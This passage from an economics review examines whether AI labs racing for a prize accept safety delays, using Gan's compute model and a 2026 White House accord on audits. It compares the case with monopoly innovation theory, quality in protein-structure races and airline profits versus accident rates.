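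A lab that slows down reaches the dangerous stages knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer in each. At full speed, one more month of delay removes about 10.8 percentage points of hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. The net reduction, which Gan calls the value of a month, is 8.3 points after rounding. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and they would not slow down either while racing or under a common rule.

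The model's most important assumption about whether growth makes developers safer is that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. If a lab's compute grows eightfold and the share stays at 5%, the lab learns about safety no faster than before, while its capability research goes nearly three times as fast. This assumption is probably too pessimistic about growth, since safety experiments need chips too, and Gan lists it among the model's limits.

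### Why a lab refuses a delay that would benefit all three

Suppose three labs are tied in a race and one of them considers finishing a month late. The winner gets a prize, commercial leadership, worth 3 units. Each lab also has a business worth 1 unit whether or not it wins, so with a one-in-three chance of the prize it expects 2 units in total. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

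A month's delay postpones all of the lab's earnings, which lowers their value by 0.25% at an annual discount rate of 3%. Gan also assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so the delay lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. That reduces its expected earnings by 0.05 units, or 2.5%. The total loss is 2.75%.

In return, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. But each lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so if the delay reduces the hazard along the lab's own path by *V*, the industry's hazard falls by *V*/3. The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

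The same reasoning works for any number of labs, *N*. Let *r* be the monthly discount rate, *k* the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and *p* the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to gain. A lab accepts one more month if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*, which simplifies to *V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

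If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the labs together get the full benefit of the reduction in hazard. The delay is then worth accepting if *V* ≥ *r*, which is 0.25%. A racing lab therefore needs 33 times as much safety to accept the same delay.

Of the 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the prize for the remaining 7.5. The hazard externality is the danger from a lab's speed that falls on its rivals, which the lab therefore ignores. This split doesn't show that prizes are the main cause of racing in the real industry, because nobody has measured what a month's lead is worth. Gan chose *k* to make three racing labs settle on 50% research, so the prize had to make up whatever discounting and the externality didn't. The resulting value of *k* isn't extreme, though, since it gives a lab a full year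 ahead of two level rivals a 55% chance of winning.

### Two labs, three labs and more

The condition for accepting delay gets harder to meet as labs join. The required saving is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. In Gan's calculations, this makes a large difference to the outcome:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
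|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

With four labs, the value of a month never reaches 10.6%, so the labs put 5% into safety and the rest into capability research, leaving nothing for customers.

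The 69 months under a common rule are hard to take literally. Compute keeps doubling every six months, so by the end each lab has about 2,900 times what it started with, and even 0.06% of that exceeds its entire original supply. Investors would have to pay for the chips through nearly six years of slow progress. The version with a 12-month limit is more realistic, because rivals outside the rule would eventually catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped. Even perfect coordination leaves a 47% risk within that limit.

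A single cautious lab can lower the risk on its own. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from binding all three labs. Whether rivals slow down or speed up in response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business.

The equations also imply that if more funding doubled every lab's compute, three labs would still finish on the same date with the same risk. They are already going as fast as they want to, given the danger, so each would halve its research share to 25%. But four labs already use all the compute they can and would still like to go faster. Doubling their compute would shorten takeoff from 14.6 months to about 11.5 and raise the risk from 81% to about 86%. This difference between three and four labs resembles the critical number of firms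 in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, except that here extra resources never make the labs safer. That is partly because the safety share is fixed, and partly because serving customers earns the labs nothing in this model, so they lose nothing by moving compute away from customers.

In Gan's model, each new lab also adds to the total compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among the labs. Gan's main case assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may race less hard as others join, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

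### More safety work, and a faster race

Gan then forces every lab to spend more of its compute on safety. Raising the share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The risk would have fallen further if the labs hadn't responded by increasing capability research. The third column below, calculated from Gan's equations, gives the risk if they had kept capability research at 50%.

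| Safety share | Research share once labs react | Risk if labs had not reacted | Risk once labs react | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | about 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | about 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs speed up because, with better safety knowledge, another month of delay removes less danger. The month is then worth less than the 8.3% they require, so they don't wait. At a 25% safety share, the speedup cancels about a quarter of the safety improvement. The labs might speed up further if they could, but with 25% going to safety and 75% to research, they have nothing left for customers.

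More safety work makes the labs safer by 21 percentage points, even though they respond by racing harder. Anyone judging the labs by their safety budgets alone would overestimate this improvement, and would wrongly conclude that the labs had become less safe if they looked only at speed. Gan also assumes steeply diminishing returns. Half of all safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated compute, so a fivefold increase in the safety share speeds up learning by only 62%. If compute matters more than Gan assumes, a bigger safety share would achieve more.

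Gan, not the labs, sets the labs' safety share in this game. If the labs could choose, they would move their customers' compute into safety, because customers bring in no money in the model. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether a lab that grows richer will choose to spend more on safety. The 5% also isn't comparable with the safety share that Anthropic has measured, because the two have different denominators.

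### How much depends on the scenario

Many people would put the risk well below 75%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The model requires the risk given a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher than either estimate because neither assumes one. Gan reruns the model with 25% as a cautious alternative.

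In that case, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%. This is still almost seven times the reduction required under a common rule, but a common rule lowers risk by only 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize also matters less. Removing it closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule in the 75% scenario, but 69% in the 25% scenario.

Those percentages depend on removing the prize first. If each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, removing the prize would account for only 39% of the gap in the 75% scenario and 20% in the other. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any private reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the first scenario and 44% in the second. Gan's headline result, that removing the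 contest closes over 90% of the gap, therefore comes from the order that gives the prize the largest share.

Below a risk of about 11.8%, the calibration fails because no value of *k* makes three labs settle on 50% research. Discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past it. At a 10% risk, for example, a month of delay is worth 0.63%, but the labs would require 0.75% even if there were no prize. Labs that believed the risk was that low would race harder than in the main scenario.

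The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same 75% risk is then spread over fewer months, so each month of waiting is more dangerous and rushing becomes more attractive. With *k* at its original value, labs facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research. With a 36-month takeoff, that share falls to 33% and the risk is 66%.

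The fit also depends on two more assumptions. The first is that a year's pause for safety work at the start would cut the risk to 40%. If the figure were above about 49%, no *k* would fit. The second is that half the danger comes from having models in use and half from improving them. The fit fails if models in use account for more than about 79% of the danger. The exact outcomes deserve little trust. A more reliable result is that a lab racing for a prize demands far more safety per month of delay than a common rule would require, which holds in both of Gan's risk scenarios.

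### Whose compute should pay for safety?

Developers could get more compute for safety by taking it from customers or from capability research. The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options. Its model has one regulated lab and no rivals, with the same 18-month takeoff and 75% risk.

Taking compute for safety work from customers leaves every capability on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research no longer needs after takeoff. If most of that compute can go straight to customers, they gain a lot from finishing on time, so it is better to take the compute for safety work from them alone. Otherwise, research should give up some compute too. In the main scenario, the better choice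 changes at the point where customers would get 63.5% of the compute after takeoff.

If customers give up about 2.1 months' worth of the services they would normally receive during takeoff, and the lab spends the freed compute on safety early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. In the 25% scenario, it falls to 14%. Cutting research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Larger cuts to services become harder on customers, so more of the compute should then come from research. If capability research takes more than about 64% of a lab's compute, cutting it does less harm than cutting services from the start, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

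These results are encouraging for large commercial developers, which have many customers whose compute they could redirect to safety. But they depend on capability research not taking that compute too. The one-lab model holds research to a fixed share, whereas in the race, labs free to choose their own research share took compute from customers for speed as well as for safety. A minimum for safety would therefore work better with a limit on capability research. Redirecting customers' compute would also reduce a real company's revenue, and neither model deducts that loss from the lab's budget.

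In the companion paper, Gan also finds that a lab should usually let safety compute fall relative to customer compute during takeoff. This is the opposite of some economic models of growth, in which a society should shift resources towards safety as it gets richer. Gan's result follows because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger ahead, and because customers' compute becomes more valuable as models improve. A developer whose safety share falls as it grows may therefore be following a sensible plan, but only if that share started high.

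### When two firms can hold back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once and keeps to it, so labs can't sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, so a firm that speeds up must expect its rival to respond.

Both firms would gain from holding back if the danger from racing outweighed the extra profits from speed. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and safety work advances at 60% of racing speed. If they slow to the pace of safety work, their profits grow by 12% a year and they run no risk of disaster. Both are better off slowing down if the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 8% a year. In general, the hazard must exceed (1 − *g*) × *G*, where *g* is the speed of safety work relative to racing and *G* is the growth rate of profits when both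 race. Even when both would gain from slowing down, they can end up racing, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too.

Faster safety work and a lower discount rate both make restraint easier to sustain. A company's source of funding could affect its discount rate. Investors who want their money back quickly care less about the later profits that a disaster would destroy, so patient investors should favour restraint. But racing remains possible even if safety work advances almost as fast as capability, at least when the hazard rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety work.

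The two models lead to different conclusions about voluntary promises to slow down. Gan expects such a promise to fail because each lab would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep the promise if the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. Real companies can change course within weeks, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion, but they have more than one rival to watch and can hide their strongest AI systems.

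### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Accord is voluntary and covers audits, not the speed of development. It uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

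The one-page Accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards.

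*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding". The pact has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the audit results. Its text includes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the pact was only "a start", and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described it as a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

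Gan predicts that the Accord won't slow the race. It doesn't change the number of labs, the prize, the discount rate or the reward for a head start, so a racing lab still requires a hazard reduction of 8.3% before it accepts another month. The audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety work. If they raised every lab's safety share to 25%, the risk would fall to 53.6%, as before. If they made safety research 25% more productive, it would fall to 66%, compared with 63% if the labs didn't speed up in response. The Accord requires neither improvement. Turning its four layers into law would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

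The prediction follows almost directly from the model's set-up, in which only a lab's own choice of research share can slow it down. Real audits might also slow labs down. If every company had to wait three months for an outside evaluator before training its next model, all of them would be delayed together and none would lose its place, much as under a common rule. The Accord contains no such waiting period. Audits could also let companies see one another's hidden capabilities sooner, which Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest would help, but without a duty to publish the audit results, this would depend on what companies chose to share.

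Early commentary dealt more with self-regulation than with speed. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the Accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies could agree on a common pace at their regular meetings, but competition law may be one obstacle. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A joint limit on research would probably raise more, so the companies might need the government's permission to slow down together.

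## Market power and the quality of innovation: the race to solve protein structures

Competition law, which could stop AI developers from agreeing to slow down, is based on the idea that rivalry between companies generally benefits their customers. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether rivalry also encourages innovation. This matters for AI safety because a dominant developer would leave more time for safety checks if it innovated slowly, and less if it used its profits to innovate faster.

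Most of this research measures how much companies invent, and very little measures how carefully they do it. Some of the best evidence on care comes from biologists racing to work out the shapes of proteins.

### Do monopoly profits help or hinder invention?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power (the ability to charge well above cost) produce much of the world's technical progress. Research is expensive and often fails. A firm with steady profits can pay for it, and the hope of further profits makes it worthwhile. If imitators immediately pushed prices down to cost, firms could not fund research and would have no reason to try.

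Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gives another reason why size might help. Inventors are hard to insure against failure, because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed. But a large corporation with many small projects can in effect insure itself, since its successes pay for its failures.

Arrow is better known for an argument on the other side. A monopolist that invents something better replaces a product that was already making money, so it gains only the difference in profit. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a gadget costs $60 to make, nobody would pay $100 for it, and each dollar off that price brings in another thousand buyers. A monopolist does best by charging $80, selling 20,000 gadgets and making a profit of $400,000. If the industry is competitive, firms charge $60, sell 40,000 gadgets between them and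 make no profit.

Now someone finds a way to make the gadget for $50. The monopolist would cut its price to $75 and make $625,000, which is $225,000 more than before. An outside inventor could charge the competitive firms a royalty of $10 a gadget, the most they would pay before going back to the old method, and collect $400,000. If the invention cost $300,000 to develop, only the outsider would go ahead.

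| Cost of a gadget after the invention | Monopolist's profit, before and after | Monopolist's gain | Outside inventor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $400,000, then $625,000 | $225,000 | $400,000 |
| $10 | $400,000, then $2,025,000 | $1,625,000 | $2,025,000 |

The outsider's gain is 1.8 times the monopolist's for the modest invention, but only 1.25 times for the big one. Arrow proved that this ratio always falls as the invention gets bigger. So the replacement effect would make a dominant AI developer slowest to pursue small improvements. It would do little to deter the developer from pursuing something worth far more than its existing products, as AGI presumably would be.

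The effect also requires a monopolist that nobody can challenge. Arrow treats a firm with a temporary lead in a market that others can enter as closer to a competitive firm than to a monopolist. If a rival would otherwise release the new product, the monopolist will lose its old profits anyway, so it has no reason to hold back.

Arrow's example is also about making the same thing more cheaply. *Product Innovation Incentives* models new products and finds that the ranking reverses if the new product is better, so that a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a firm that would compete with the old product's seller. This is probably because the monopolist can keep the old product's price up, whereas a separate seller would cut it. New AI models are usually both better and cheaper, so it isn't clear which result applies to them.

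Arrow allows one general exception, which may matter more for safety than for capability. A monopolist may keep more of the benefit of its discoveries because fewer competitors can copy them. As Trout argued, AI developers underinvest in safety research partly because rivals also benefit from the results. A developer with most of the market would get most of that benefit, so it should be willing to pay for more safety research.

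### Which firms speed up and which give up

Schumpeter and Arrow may each be right about different firms. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and treated an industry as more competitive when its profits were smaller relative to its sales. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell. It peaked near the middle of the sample, in industries where profits after the cost of capital were about 5% of sales.

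A successful invention can itself reduce competition, which would distort this comparison. Aghion and colleagues therefore also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation and the European single market, and found a curve of much the same shape.

Their explanation depends on how far apart the firms are. Say an industry has two firms, and a firm that is ahead earns $100 million a year while the other earns nothing. If the two are level and competition is gentle, each earns $40 million, so pulling ahead is worth $60 million. If competition is fierce, level firms cut their prices to cost and earn nothing, so pulling ahead is worth $100 million. Fiercer competition therefore makes level firms innovate faster.

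A laggard responds in the opposite way. When competition is gentle, catching up is worth $40 million a year to it. When competition is fierce, catching up earns it nothing except a chance to take the lead later, so it puts in less effort. More industries consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard where competition is intense, so innovation eventually falls. The data also fit the model's predictions that competitive industries have wider technological gaps between firms and that the curve is steeper where firms are close together.

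Frontier AI, with five developers in the top tier for compute, looks more like an industry of evenly matched firms, so stiffer competition would probably speed up innovation, which agrees with most of the race models. But firms that fall behind and do less research aren't necessarily safer. In some race models, and in the experiment with pairs of players, those who fell behind took more risks. Patent counts can't show whether these firms are safer, because a firm can do less research and less checking at the same time.

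An earlier version of the study, the working paper *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002), dealt more directly with funding. It predicted that firms under more pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak, and found that British patenting fitted this prediction. This suggests that heavy borrowing could keep even a dominant developer moving quickly. The prediction deserves less weight than the rest of the study because the published article leaves it out.

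### Why a fast innovator may or may not be careful

Speed is how soon a new product arrives, and care is how thoroughly its maker has tested and refined it by then. The two often conflict, but a company can be slow and careless if nothing pushes it to improve, or fast and careful if it has plenty of testers.

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence explained why a monopolist may choose the wrong level of quality even when it has all the time it needs. For example, an AI developer might charge everyone the same price and have 50 business subscribers who would pay up to $30 a month and 50 individuals who would pay up to $20. Ignoring other costs, it earns the most by charging $20 and keeping everyone. A more reliable model would cost $4 per subscriber and would be worth an extra $10 to each business but only $1 to each individual.

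On average the improvement is worth $5.50, which is more than it costs. But the developer can't charge more than $21 without losing the individuals, so it would be $3 worse off per subscriber if it made the improvement. Raising the price further and serving only the businesses would also leave it worse off than before, so it keeps selling the unreliable model.

If it were the individuals who valued reliability at $10, the developer could raise its price to $30 and keep every subscriber. It would then pay for the improvement even at a cost of $7 per subscriber, which is more than the improvement is worth to the average subscriber. A monopolist can therefore supply too little quality or too much, because the customers closest to leaving limit what it can charge. Spence pointed out that regulators have a related problem, since they can't tell from market prices what quality is worth to the average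 customer.

AI developers can reduce this problem by selling different versions at different prices, but that does not help outsiders whom their models might harm.

### How biologists race to publish protein structures

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape. Knowing the shape helps biologists understand what the protein does and helps chemists design drugs that act on it. To find the shape, a team usually has to get the protein to form crystals, which takes patience and a lot of luck. The team then fires X-rays at the crystals, records how they scatter, and builds a model of the atoms that fits the pattern. More work on the crystals or the model usually gives a more accurate result.

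Scientists want to publish first because priority brings credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein estimated that runners-up in these races are nearly 20% less likely to get into a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein then examined how the races affect the quality of the work.

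In their model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a structure before publishing it. Leaving aside impatience, the expected reward is

potential × quality × expected share of the credit

where potential is how important the protein is and quality rises with time spent. Waiting improves quality but increases the risk that someone else publishes first.

For example, suppose a runner-up gets 80% of the credit a winner would, and a rival is certainly working on the same protein. The rival may have started at any time from a year earlier to a year later. Each extra month then lowers the scientist's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, which reduces the credit the scientist can expect by just under 1%. So the scientist should publish as soon as another month of work would improve quality by less than that. If there were only a 10% chance of a rival, the scientist should keep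 working until another month would improve quality by less than 0.1%.

The protein's importance affects this decision only indirectly, by attracting more rivals, since it multiplies the reward whatever the scientist does. In the model, spending money improves a scientist's chance of starting a project, but only time improves quality. If every laboratory became richer, more of them would therefore race, and their work would get worse.

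### Measuring importance, speed and care

The test uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which journals require scientists to deposit their structures. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 of them, each the first of its kind. To measure potential, they used facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations a structure would receive in three years. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in citations.

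The study measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the structure's deposit in the archive. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the longest stage. For quality, it combined three standard measures: the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back for testing, and the share of amino acids at physically implausible angles. The archive checks these itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

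Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were 60% more likely to be part of a race. Ordinary laboratories finished them two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a typical structure down to about the bottom quarter. Slightly more people worked on the important proteins, but the extra staff didn't prevent the fall in quality.

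Adjusting for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. Most of the gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't explain all of it.

### What happens without the race

A better test compares other laboratories with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, and have much less reason to worry about publishing first. If quality fell with importance only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall by the same amount in both.

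Quality fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the genomics groups and 0.7 in other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 to competition, and consider this estimate conservative because the genomics groups may race a little too. The genomics groups also spent longer on important proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on them.

These groups are larger as well as less competitive, with an average of eight scientists per structure, compared with fewer than five in other groups. Their better work on important proteins might therefore reflect greater resources rather than less competition. But on unimportant proteins, which hardly anyone was racing to solve, their structures were about as good as those from other groups. Size alone doesn't seem to have made the genomics groups more careful, although extra staff might help most with difficult proteins.

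The genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, largely because they rarely stopped to write a paper. So speed alone didn't make the work worse. Quality seems to suffer when researchers cut short the work that improves a structure.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. Researchers race to solve human proteins more often than similar proteins from other species, because human proteins matter more for medicine. Hill and Stein used this difference to estimate the effect of competition. In a survey experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with either a 90% or a 10% chance of a rival.

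| Comparison | Effect on speed | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in genomics groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Extra competition over human proteins | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival very likely instead of unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% fewer planned checks |

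In the survey, scientists cut their planned time by a third but gave up very few checks. They cut back more on repeating key experiments and running additional ones, by 5% to 10%. Respondents may have overstated their diligence, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. Competition also shortened projects in all the other fields Hill and Stein surveyed, from ecology to optics, and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them.

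### What the rushed work cost

Later scientists closed most of the quality gap. It shrank by about three-quarters when Hill and Stein used the best version of each structure that anyone eventually deposited. But the better version took four years on average to appear, and the second team usually had to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch.

They estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. The lower figure seems more believable, because the upper one counts every repeated structure, including many that were no better than the original. Even the lower figure is more than twice the cost of the American programme that funded many of the genomics groups.

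In the early days of structural biology, researchers had a way of avoiding this waste. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave the protein alone, so the team could take its time. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and biologists now tend to keep their projects secret. Hill and Stein mention the custom as a historical example and don't estimate how much it improved quality.

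Some journals have instead tried to reduce the reward for publishing first, by promising to treat a paper that comes second as if it were new. Hill and Stein do not recommend less competition overall, because rivalry also makes scientists work harder and share their results sooner.

### How far this carries over to AI

The protein races suggest that the advantage of finishing first doesn't have to be enormous to make people rush. Scientists hurry even though a runner-up keeps most of the citations. AI developers may have stronger reasons to hurry because they compete for customers, investors and staff, though a developer that comes second can also earn billions. Nobody has measured the advantage of finishing first in AI well enough to compare it with the advantage in protein research.

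Commercial inventors may well behave like the biologists. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review new work, connects an early draft of Hill and Stein's study to the worry that patents encourage inventors to file first and refine their inventions less. The reviewer adds that this effect has been difficult to measure.

Quality is much easier to check in the archive than in AI. The same software can score every protein structure, and another scientist can look up the result. No equivalent score exists for whether an AI model will behave safely in every situation. Outsiders are therefore less likely to notice that an AI developer has cut corners before something goes wrong, which should make rushing more tempting for developers than for biologists.

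Repair is harder to compare across the two fields. An AI developer can often fix an ordinary fault in a chatbot within days, much faster than biologists can replace a poor structure, but it couldn't undo a catastrophe. The finding that later work recovers most of the lost quality is therefore reassuring only about faults that can be corrected.

The difference in size probably matters most for the question of funding. In a university laboratory, the same handful of people do the experiment, check it and write the paper, so a deadline leaves less time for checking. A large AI developer can have hundreds of people testing a model while others build the next one. More funding could therefore make AI development more careful, a possibility that Hill and Stein's model leaves out. But money can't replace time for every kind of check, since some problems appear only after months of use, and outside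 evaluators need time whatever the developer's budget.

### What this means for a dominant AI developer

No frontier developer is dominant in Arrow's sense today. The literature gives two reasons to expect more safety work from a developer that nobody could challenge. It could take its time, like the early crystallographers whose colleagues left them alone, and it would keep more of the benefit of its own safety research. It would also have less reason to rush out small improvements, although a very large prize could still tempt it to move fast.

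A developer that merely leads and fears being overtaken would instead have to keep innovating to protect its profits, and it could spend extra funding on the race. Market share alone is therefore a poor guide to how much time a company thinks it has. A developer with 60% of the market and a rival three months behind may be in more of a hurry than one with 30% and no serious rival in its niche.

Even a secure monopolist might not use its spare time for safety. The genomics groups had a public mission to produce useful structures, but a company could take the extra profit instead. Spence's argument suggests that a monopolist would provide the reliability its most hesitant customers want, which could be more or less than the average customer wants.

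None of these studies measures how much a dominant firm spends on preventing harm to outsiders, or whether that spending keeps up as the firm grows. They also provide little evidence about companies that grow mainly on investors' money. Schumpeter's large firm paid for research from existing profits. A frontier developer that has promised its investors rapid growth could have a dominant firm's budget and still be under as much pressure as a laboratory afraid of coming second.

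## Airline profits and accident rates

Airlines offer the best-studied test of whether money makes a company safer. American airlines must report their finances and accidents, so economists can compare the two over decades. Accidents are hard to hide because the official definition requires a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.

Airlines can also spend less on safety without their customers noticing, by postponing maintenance, hiring less experienced pilots, shortening training or keeping old planes in service. Even a crash can have little effect on an airline's stock-market value. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) cites an estimate that the average loss was 1%, or $4.5 million.

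Economists became more interested in the question after 1978, when the American government stopped controlling fares and routes. Critics of deregulation argued that competition would reduce profits and that airlines would respond by skimping on safety.

### Profits one year, accidents the next

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. An airline with revenue of $100 million and operating costs of $95 million has a margin of 5%.

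Rose compared each airline's margin in one year with its accidents in the next. Crashes are expensive, so a comparison within the same year could link accidents to low profits even if profits had no effect on safety. The delay also gives a cut in maintenance time to do damage. In the model,

expected accidents = flights × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

where *b* measures the effect of profit. The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's accumulated experience, its share of international flights and whether it was based in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. Rose also allowed for the year, because flying became much safer over the period for reasons that had nothing to do with any one airline's profits.

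The estimate of *b* was −0.97, which means that if an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in the data, its expected accident rate fell by about 7.4% the following year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

An airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect 6.8 accidents in a decade at the lower margin and 6.3 at the higher one, so the extra profit would prevent one accident every twenty years. That effect would be too small to detect in a single airline's record, but the same increase in margin across an industry with five million flights a year would prevent more than one accident a year.

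This estimate falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. Good managers may both make money and avoid accidents, which would produce a link between profits and safety even if neither affected the other. Comparing an airline with itself removes differences in management quality that stay constant, but it can't rule out that a new management team improved both profits and safety.

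Rose's later review, *Fear of Flying?* (1991), estimates that a five-point rise in margin reduces accidents by about 5% and fatal accidents by more than 15%. The estimate for fatal accidents is much less certain, because the average airline had only one every six years.

### Why the largest airlines looked different

The average combines different results for small and large airlines. Rose divided the airlines into 15 small, 14 medium and 6 large. The table shows the effect of a five-point rise in margin, calculated from Rose's estimates that compare each airline with itself over time. Incidents are hazardous events that don't cause serious harm, and the data on them cover 26 of the airlines from 1981 to 1986.

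| Average flights a year | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | 3% fewer, which could easily be chance | 4% more |

The differences in the accident column could also be chance. Those in the incident column almost certainly aren't, but airlines have some freedom over which incidents they report. The odd result for the largest airlines might mean only that they reported more incidents when they were doing well. Even the "small" airlines were fairly big by industry standards, because Rose had to leave out commuter airlines for lack of data.

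Rose suggests several reasons why profits might matter less at large airlines. They can borrow more easily in a bad year. The public knows more about their safety, because an airline with many flights soon builds up a meaningful record. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may also watch them more closely. Rose's data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for AI. If easier borrowing explains the pattern, size itself protects safety, but if closer FAA scrutiny explains it, a large AI developer without a comparable regulator wouldn't get the same protection.

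The FAA has at times given large airlines more attention. In 1998, it introduced a more thorough inspection system and applied it first to ten large airlines because it didn't have enough inspectors to cover the rest, according to *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008), a staff report for the National Transportation Safety Board.

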